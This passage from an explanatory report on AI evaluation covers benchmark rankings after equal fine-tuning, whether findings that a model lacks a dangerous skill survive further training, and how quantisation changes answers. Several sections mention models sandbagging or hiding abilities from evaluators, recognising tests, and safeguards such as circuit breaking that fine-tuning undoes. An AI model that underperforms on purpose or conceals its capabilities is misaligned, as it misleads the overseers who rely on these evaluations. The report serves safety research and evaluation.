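In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turn this into a causal claim. In their model, the release period affects both compute and the amount of practice, compute may also affect practice, and all three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe how much a model has practised, because developers rarely publish their training data. But they can set the amount by fine-tuning, an intervention they write as do(T = t), where T is the amount of practice. This lets them split the newer models' lead into a part that comes from practice and a remainder.

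| Part of the lead | MMLU (standard error) | GSM8K (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Through practice | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |
| Everything else | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |

The split assumes, among other things, that fine-tuning after pretraining works like practice during pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish older from newer models using only their compute and accuracy. It was right 65 percent of the time for MMLU and 74 percent for GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, these figures fell to 52 and 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

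Practice also has to saturate, meaning that beyond some amount, more practice makes no difference. Otherwise a model that started with more practice would still be ahead after every model received the same extra amount. Older models caught up, which is some evidence of saturation. Finally, the equations are linear apart from the effect of compute, so they assume that a given amount of practice adds the same number of points to any model.

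The GSM8K finding of "no significant difference" also rests on an imprecise estimate. The 90 percent interval for the remaining gap runs from about −5.3 to +5.3 points, compared with −1.9 to +1.1 for MMLU. With a tolerance of 3 points, the MMLU gap counts as closed, but the GSM8K gap could still be larger than that.

### Practice and emergence

Unequal practice could also explain some of the sudden jumps in ability known as emergence. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation before fine-tuning and 95 percent after.

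Many of the smaller models had apparently learned some of the answers but couldn't pick the right letter. All-or-nothing marking doesn't explain the jump in this case, because the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each option. Cloze evaluation gave a smoother curve even with ordinary accuracy.

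On GSM8K, the starting point also fell, from 2.2 × 10²² operations to 1.3 × 10²¹ after 320,000 examples, though here the models may have been learning mathematics as they practised. Unequal practice also cannot explain why some of Zhao and colleagues' addition models succeeded and others failed, since they had all practised the same task.

### Rankings across 24 benchmarks

If a model ranking that changes on one test also predicts the ranking on other tests, that is a good sign that it is better than the old one. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked for this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They compared 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own training set, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and kept the version that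 did best on a separate set of validation questions.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A pair of models is in the same order if both benchmarks rank the same model higher. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

When every model got the same preparation, the average tau over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks disagreed on average about the order of 12 percent of model pairs, down from 24 percent. Tau between the two mathematics tests rose more, from 0.55 to 0.84.

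These figures seem fairly stable. An earlier version of the study, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), used fixed fine-tuning settings and found a rise from 0.51 to 0.74. In the final version, treating models as tied when their scores didn't differ significantly gave 0.58 and 0.77.

The choice of benchmarks could matter more. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, and these might have shown less agreement. They dropped another because its original ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. Including it would have made agreement before fine-tuning look worse. On 22 of the remaining 24 benchmarks, the model chooses among given answers, so the results may not carry over to long written solutions or software tasks.

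A larger limitation is that much of the agreement comes from comparing big models with small ones. Almost any sensible test will put a 14-billion-parameter model above one with 70 million parameters. Among models of similar size, agreement is much lower:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau as released | Tau after identical preparation |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
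| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Preparation improved agreement in every group. But with a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks still rank 36 percent of model pairs in opposite order, compared with 50 percent for random rankings. Someone choosing between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can't rely on one benchmark to predict the ranking on another.

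Zhang and colleagues expected this, because a model's performance after preparation depends strongly on its pretraining compute, and comparing models of the same size removes most of the differences in compute. They also found that a single underlying factor, which rose with compute, explained 86 percent of the variation in scores after preparation, up from 70 percent before. Rankings after preparation are consistent largely because they reflect how much compute went into each model.

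### The same fine-tuning for coding agents

The original rankings mostly held in recent studies that applied identical fine-tuning to base models intended for software work. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models the same 16.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix real software problems. They scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2. The versions that the developers had post-trained in their own ways had publicly reported scores of 38.8, 60.5 and 69.2, respectively.

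*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that four base models ranked in the same order before and after fine-tuning on 70,000 examples, but it presents this only as a consistency check because there were so few models. A random ranking would match a given order one time in six with three models and one time in 24 with four. The gaps between models in the three-model comparison were also large, so a modest change in scores couldn't have reversed the ranking.

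Rankings are harder to preserve when models are closely matched. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model, compares checkpoints from one pretraining run before and after the same light fine-tuning. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, another measure of agreement where 1 means identical order, was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for ten later ones. One of the earlier checkpoints rose from sixth place to first.

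Chance must account for some of the reshuffling, because the base scores of the ten later checkpoints differed by only 1.2 points and the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. The tests before and after fine-tuning were also different. But chance probably doesn't explain all of the reshuffling. Over the last part of the run, the scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9 while the base scores stayed around 65, so someone looking only at base scores would have concluded that the extra pretraining didn't help.

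Base scores can also be a poor guide when the final task is very different. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that base models' accuracy on common knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their scores on HealthBench, an open-ended health test, after instruction tuning.

### Preparation by reinforcement learning

Train-before-test needs suitable practice data, and many benchmarks don't have any. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, offer a version that needs only one example with a known answer. It has two stages:

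1. The model practises on that single example with reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format of the task.
2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

The second stage never uses the real answers, but it can fail badly without the first. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small Qwen model trained without the single example learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 percent of the time, because it earned the reward whenever its answers matched each other.

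Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap nearly disappeared after all the models received the same preparation. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model and kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, while learning from a stronger model can produce more lasting gains.

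The size of the fall is uncertain because the 27-point figure uses scores from the original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. For example, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, and its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0 to 46.3. The extra practice seems unlikely to have made the fine-tuned model worse at mathematics, so different testing conditions may explain part of the change. Still, the gap shrank from 49 points to 6, mostly because the base model improved.

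"Familiarity" may also not be the right word. Several of the fine-tuned versions owed their lead to reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the base model then received that kind of training too. Its improvement shows that the gain is easy to reproduce without much labelled data. It is harder to tell whether the model learned a format or learned to reason better. Wang and Heckel did rule out simple overfitting to the test, because models trained on half of the MATH500 questions did about as well on the other half.

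Their paper also contains the clearest evidence that the original method depends on the practice data. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point when they changed the single example. The comparison favors the new method, because switching whole datasets is a much bigger change than switching one example. They also ran this check on only one model, so it shows that scores depend on the practice data but not whether rankings do.

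The type of preparation can also matter. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after training on example answers can be misleading about the score after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Qwen3 models trained on different sets of examples had similar scores after reinforcement learning.

### Present performance and potential

Giving every model the same preparation changes what the evaluation measures. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a measure of potential, meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend it alongside ordinary testing. The method is most useful to a developer choosing a base model to train further. A hospital that plans to use a model as released needs to know how well it works now, not whether a rival would do better after a week of training.

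Such a developer could instead pick an ordinary benchmark that resembles the intended use. Zhang and colleagues reply that even benchmarks for the same skill often rank models differently when the models are tested as released, that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that people usually adapt models before using them.

A harder objection is that equal preparation may favour models that learn quickly. *No Second Run* describes a model's score after an amount N of fine-tuning data as

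s(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N/N₀)

where b is the score at the first measurement, N₀ is the amount of data used by then, and k is the number of points gained each time the data increases tenfold. Suppose model A starts at 50 and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, and model B starts at 40 and gains 12. With ten times the initial data, A leads by 55 to 52. With a hundred times, B leads by 64 to 60. Both comparisons give the models equal preparation, and they produce opposite rankings.

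Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would answer that models need not only equal preparation but enough of it that more would make little difference. That works if the learning curves flatten out, which an evaluator needs to check by testing at several amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that their rankings aren't just a product of the fine-tuning. They ranked base models by how well they predicted recent text before any fine-tuning, and this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average tau 0.78). For models that had already been instruction-tuned, the figure was only 0.51.

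Fine-tuning models before testing them is also slow. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel estimate that it took 32 times as long as testing alone, and that their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save money by using fewer benchmarks, because the rankings carry over from one to another. That argument is good for models of very different sizes but weak for models of similar size. Wang and Heckel's method also needs no training set, but it uses majority voting, which doesn't suit code because correct programs can be written in many ways. They haven't tried it on tasks that take many steps.

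The biggest practical obstacle to train-before-test is that some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their closed models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies, and argue that wider use of the method would give them a reason to allow fine-tuning. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone who has to compare closed models today. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a partial substitute that requires no access to the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, five examples raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

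## Does a finding that a model cannot do something survive further training?

An evaluator who tested the Pythia models on MMLU only before they were trained on multiple-choice questions might have concluded that they couldn't answer exam questions. A mistake about exam questions does little harm, but developers also release models partly because the models failed tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Further training might enable those models to pass.

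### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that breaks into a well-secured test computer has shown that it can do so, unless it got lucky or had seen the answer. A failure has more possible explanations. Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, may have been weak because the evaluator wrote a poor prompt or left out a useful tool. The model may have the relevant knowledge but little practice with that kind of task. It may have refused to help, or it may have sandbagged, meaning it underperformed on purpose.

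Refusal alone can make a capable model look incapable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b done shortly before the company published the model's weights. The version meant for release scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. Human experts score about 20 percent, and a copy that OpenAI had trained to answer and trained further in biology scored higher than the experts.

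A developer therefore needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with safeguards to learn what ordinary users can get from it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely reported both. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, even though customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 models on data of their choice. Outside evaluators also mostly tested versions with safeguards. These findings date from early 2025, and practice may have changed since.

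Testing a version without safeguards still gives only a lower bound on the risk, as Bowen and colleagues point out, because evaluators can't always bring out a model's full ability. To see why, let D be the set of altered models that someone could make from the original, s(m) the score of altered model m, and c the danger threshold. The claim that nobody can make the model dangerous is then

max s(m) < c, taken over every m in D

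Each test gives the score of only one altered model, and the maximum may be higher. Evaluators also can't assess the claim until someone specifies D. They can investigate what a small group could do with a million dollars of computing and the methods published so far, but not what anyone could ever do with a model.

What belongs in D depends on the danger. For misuse, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning uncovers a skill or teaches it from scratch, because the resulting copy is equally dangerous. If the worry is that a model is concealing a skill and might use it after release, only skills it already has are relevant, so a test that teaches the skill would exaggerate the risk.

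### Testing with a stand-in for the attacker

Evaluators cannot test every altered version of a model, so they can try to build one at least as capable as any an attacker could make. They choose a harm and a way to measure it, then design a safer task that requires similar skills. Specialists use prompts, tools and fine-tuning to raise the model's score on that task as far as they can. The evaluators treat the result as an upper estimate of what attackers could achieve.

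That last step depends on how the team compares with the attackers. If the team has a hundred full-time specialists, better data and more computing power than any lone attacker, its failure is good evidence that a lone attacker would fail too, but much weaker evidence that a government would.

The comparison also goes out of date, because the team can use only the methods that exist when it runs the test, while an attacker next year can use whatever researchers have published since. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the result changes. Once the weights are public, the developer can still repeat the test but can't recall the copies, so the original verdict has to include a forecast of future methods.

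### Safety margins

Developers can build such a forecast into a verdict by leaving a safety margin. Suppose a model scores 30 on a hacking test and the danger threshold is 50. If the developer expects outsiders to add 15 points, the predicted score is 45 and the verdict "below the threshold" survives. If the expected gain is 25 points, the predicted score is 55 and the verdict fails. With s for the measured score and g for the gain, the condition is

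s + g < c

When many people will try to improve a model, the margin has to cover the best attempt, because attackers can share a dangerous model once one of them has made it. The average gain is therefore too low a value for g. Suppose the gains from attempts to improve this model follow a bell curve with an average of 15 points and a standard deviation of 8. One attempt has a 27 percent chance of adding at least 20 points, which is enough to reach the threshold. If ten teams try independently, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real teams copy each other's methods, so their results would be less independent and the chance somewhat lower.

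The margin must also cover error in the original score. On a 100-question test, a score of 30 has a margin of error of about 9 points. The true score could therefore be 39, and a gain of 15 would then take the model past the threshold.

A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. In OpenAI's study, no model broke into any of the simulated networks without hints. A model that lacks one of ten necessary skills and a model that lacks all ten would both score zero, although the first might need very little extra training. OpenAI also ran the test with hints, which can help distinguish such cases.

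### How much does further training add?

Researchers can express the gain from post-training as points on a test, or as the extra pretraining compute that would have produced the same improvement. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the compute equivalent. On both MMLU and GSM8K, fine-tuning on practice data cut the pretraining compute at which models began to beat guessing by a factor of about 17. This estimate applies only to the point at which a skill first becomes visible, but findings that a model cannot do something are often about that point.

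Most of that shift came from older models that had done little practice of this kind. Newer results suggest that the gain depends heavily on how much training a model has already had:

| Starting point | Further training or other method | Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model with 3 billion parameters | Wang and Heckel's reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 40 |
| Three base models with identical fine-tuning | The developers' own post-training instead | SWE-bench Verified | 7 to 10 |
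| gpt-oss-120b, after extensive reinforcement learning | Other elicitation methods that Wallace and colleagues tried | Hacking challenges | 4 at most |

The rows involve different models and tests, so the pattern is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because others have less to gain from further training when the developer has already trained the model extensively. Evaluators cannot safely use one general value for g.

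A developer can make the forecast easier by doing more of the further training itself. In the invented example, suppose the developer fine-tunes the model for hacking and raises its score from 30 to 44. If outsiders could then add at most 4 points, the highest predicted score is 48. The measured score is now closer to the threshold, but the verdict is more trustworthy because it depends less on a guess.

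### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues used the stand-in approach to decide whether gpt-oss-120b was safe to publish. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's place and used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, which are probably better than this attacker's would be. They tested a near-final checkpoint and relied on its similarity to the released model.

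For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. Building some of these datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. The model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because its skills improved. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created practice data to target that weakness.

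OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. The company had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about equally on average.

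Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking contest challenges and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Most of its mistakes had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. The model had already been trained heavily in general skills like these, which may be why more hacking practice helped so little.

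Whether a model can carry out an attack also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area, even after this fine-tuning. For biology, the comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if o3 was itself below the High threshold. It may have been only slightly below, since OpenAI had just begun treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

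Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why their attempt may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The weights are still public, and anyone can now use training methods that weren't available to the team in August 2025.

OpenAI's decision rested partly on a different claim, that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from open models that were already available. This claim compares models, so it could hold even if better methods made every open model more dangerous. For the same reason, it could hold for each of a series of releases while the total risk kept growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should consider the absolute level of risk too. The comparison is also uncertain because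 they fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They expect most differences in set-up to have favoured gpt-oss, so the other models' worst-case scores would probably have been higher than those they measured.

### Checking elicitation on a hidden ability

When a team fails to find an ability, it can't easily tell whether the ability is absent or its elicitation methods are weak. Researchers can test the methods by taking a model known to be good at something, training it to perform badly, and checking whether elicitation restores the original score. If the model scored 70 at first, 20 after this training and 65 after elicitation, the methods recovered 45 of the 50 lost points.

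Something similar happened in research on safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters that learned some biology related to weapons. They then applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and the model's scores on that subject fell. But the effect quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. That text couldn't have taught the model the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after circuit breaking.

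Fine-tuning a model on unrelated material can help show whether it already had a skill. When a skill appears after training on closely related examples, the training may have uncovered it or taught it, but training on something irrelevant is unlikely to have taught it.

Training that recovers planted abilities may not recover an ability that a model hides of its own accord. Such a model might underperform on only a few important tasks. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for fine-tuning and five for testing. If the model underperforms on just one of the test tasks, the fine-tuning never acts on that behaviour directly. Reinforcement learning has a related weakness, since it can't strengthen the model's best strategy if the model never tries it and so never earns a reward for it.

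Human demonstrations can also fail when a model does a task best in a way that no person would, since training it to copy people could then lower its score. Researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to measure, so tests that use planted abilities are least informative about skills that no model has yet shown.

### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

Fine-tuning has much less to recover if a model never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training more models of the same design on filtered data. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice.

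WMDP-Bio, the standard test of a model's knowledge of biology that could help with weapons, is multiple-choice, and always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of its questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the list of options. On that version, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing.

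O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only hidden it.

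The researchers found no loss of performance on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. They had deliberately made the filters broad, so the filters must have removed some harmless science too. Tests of unrelated subjects wouldn't show how much that harmed the model's knowledge of subjects close to the filtered material.

The retraining used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. That is a large amount compared with earlier studies, but a serious attacker, such as the one in OpenAI's study, could pay for thousands of times as much computing. The finding is therefore good evidence that the induced inability survives retraining on this scale, but it doesn't show whether the inability would survive much more.

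The inability also disappeared when the prompt supplied the information the models lacked. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A filtered model may therefore be able to do things with a search tool that it can't do alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model might add little.

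They also tried to strengthen the effect by training models on false biology documents. In many cases, this raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test. Since false documents shouldn't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the models got better at exploiting patterns in the questions. Fine-tuning in an elicitation study could raise scores in the same way, and the gain might be mistaken for the return of a dangerous ability.

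Removing only part of the material may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that hadn't had this reduction, and the two did about equally well on biology. The comparison is imperfect because the models are different, but the result fits the earlier example of the textbooks and worked solutions, in which either source could largely replace the other.

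### When a safety case depends on inability

Developers of frontier models now use findings that a model cannot do something to argue that their models are safe. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains why the company considers the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) to be low. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that they might change suddenly with scale, and that the models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

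In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it didn't independently test what the models could do.

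A conclusion that a model is safe because it lacks certain capabilities is fragile, since developers are constantly trying to make models more capable. Training that makes a model better at long software projects may also make it better at concealing what it does, even if its aims stay the same. The conclusion could then become false even if nothing went wrong in alignment training or monitoring.

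The remaining margin is also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't provide such a bound. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on earlier trends, the model's mistakes in open-ended work, and information from Anthropic.

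In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Research ability is different from the covert capabilities in the misalignment argument, but in both cases, once a model passes the hardest tasks available, evaluators no longer have a clear failure from which to measure a safety margin.

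## Does a result carry over to a later or altered version of the model?

Most differences between an evaluated model and the one people use come from ordinary development rather than attacks. After testing a model, a developer may train it for a few more weeks, compress it to save memory, use it to train a cheaper model or move it to new software. Each of these changes can alter the model's answers, but repeating the whole evaluation every time would be slow and expensive.

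### Checkpoints, updates and distilled copies

Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, outside testers evaluated a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI ran its own dangerous-capability tests on it. The company then released a later checkpoint. In the o1 system card, OpenAI described the difference as incremental post-training that made the model better at following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

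That judgement is fairly safe for tests of knowledge, because a little extra instruction-following training teaches a model few new facts. It is less safe for tasks that take many steps. For instance, most of gpt-oss's mistakes on hacking challenges came from weaknesses such as poor time management, which a small post-training update might fix.

The label "incremental" is also a poor guide to an update's effect. Yang and colleagues used two kinds of post-training update for the same purpose. Reinforcement learning barely changed which problems their models could solve, while training on example answers reduced the models' performance in mathematics by about two thirds.

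Distillation is a bigger change, in which the developer trains a new, usually smaller model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student has its own weights, so the teacher's score can only help predict the student's. If the teacher can't do something, its outputs can't demonstrate it, which is some evidence that the student can't do it either. But the student may have learned the skill in its own pretraining. A student can also do better than its size suggests, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill did when it kept its lead over similar models after all of them received the same preparation.

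### How compression changes answers but not scores

Developers normally store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the memory a model needs by roughly half at 8 bits and by more than two thirds at 4 bits. The rounding slightly shifts the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

Quantising a model usually has a small effect on its scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantisation methods and found that accuracy moved by at most 2 points. Yet up to 13.6 percent of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips.

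Dutta and colleagues attribute the near match between gains and losses to differences in the model's confidence. When a model is right, its chosen answer tends to be well ahead of the runner-up. Its wrong answers more often have only a narrow lead, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. This offsets two reasons to expect more losses than gains. A model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and on a question with four options, only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is correct. Under one 4-bit method, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0 percent of its right answers on MMLU and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

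Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 10 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. It loses 60 right answers. If half of the 120 changed wrong answers become correct, it also gains 60. Its accuracy is still 60 percent, but 12 percent of its answers have switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as a formula:

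new score = old score + V × (2f − 1) / N

V is the number of questions on which the outcome changed, f is the share of those changes that are gains, and N is the number of questions. In the example, V is 120 and f is one half, so the score doesn't change. If only 40 percent of the changes were gains, the score would fall by 2.4 points.

Real compressed models can come very close to the perfectly balanced case. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two Cloudflare models that pick one option from a fixed list, for example to decide whether an AI agent should call a tool. The table shows how four kinds of compression affected the larger, 27-billion-parameter model on 31,275 questions. The names in brackets are number formats.

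| Compressed version | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | −0.65 |

The remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Q4_K_M changed almost four times as many answers as Q8_0, but the scores alone would make it look like the most faithful copy.

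Most of the changes were on questions where the original model had low confidence in its answer. Its top answer had a probability below 70 percent on 17.7 percent of the questions, and those questions accounted for 79 to 99 percent of the changes, depending on the version. Neither 8-bit version changed any of the 19,233 answers that the original gave with at least 90 percent confidence.

If a model can reliably do something, it should therefore usually still be able to do it after compression. Results about skills at the edge of a model's ability are less likely to hold, as are conclusions based on a few hard tasks. Dutta and colleagues likewise saw more flips on harder tests. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16 percent of outcomes on MMLU but only 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

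Cloudflare's 27-billion-parameter model outscored its 9-billion-parameter model whichever versions of the two were compared. Versions of the larger model scored between 83.0 and 83.7, and versions of the smaller one scored between 81.3 and 82.2. If the two models had been only half a point apart, the choice of compression could have changed their ranking.

Small changes have more chances to affect the outcome of a long task. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices and compression has a 3.2 percent chance of changing each one, which is the rate for Q4_K_M in the table. If the changes are independent, 48 percent of runs will include at least one different choice. Many of those runs will still succeed, but a score on single questions is poor evidence of how many.

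### Can a cheap distance measure replace retesting?

Engineers often skip the benchmark and measure how far the compressed model's predictions have moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

p is the probability that the original model gives to a possible next token, q is the compressed model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. Computing D requires only ordinary text, so there are no test answers to grade.

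Nikolić and colleagues compared this measure with benchmark scores for 28 compressed versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model. Across all the versions, those with larger divergence tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among versions close to the original, the ones people mostly choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. Divergence among these versions still correlated with how many outcomes had changed, but it was a poor predictor of whether the changes were gains or losses.

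They also looked at coding problems that exactly one of two compressed versions solved. Choosing the version with the lower divergence on each problem identified the one that solved it only 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Distance is more useful for setting a limit on how much a score could have changed. Because f in the formula is between 0 and 1, a score can't rise or fall by more than V/N. The Q8_0 version in the table changed the outcome on 230 of 31,275 questions, so its score on those 31,275 could have moved by at most 0.74 points. That limit would be enough for someone who can accept a change of 1 point.

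A developer may be able to estimate the number of changed answers without grading a test. According to *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the share of changed answers roughly equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added noise to six models and found that all six kept their original accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Such limits depend on the text used to measure the distance, because a model could stay close to the original on encyclopedia articles but drift on chemistry.

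Altering a model can also shift its underlying scores without changing its answers. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found, in *Before the Flip*, that 4-bit quantisation flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers and barely changed accuracy. But it could still push the underlying yes-or-no scores toward those the model gives when averages replace the picture's details. If an answer has moved closer to flipping, the next alteration is more likely to flip it.

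### The same weights on different software

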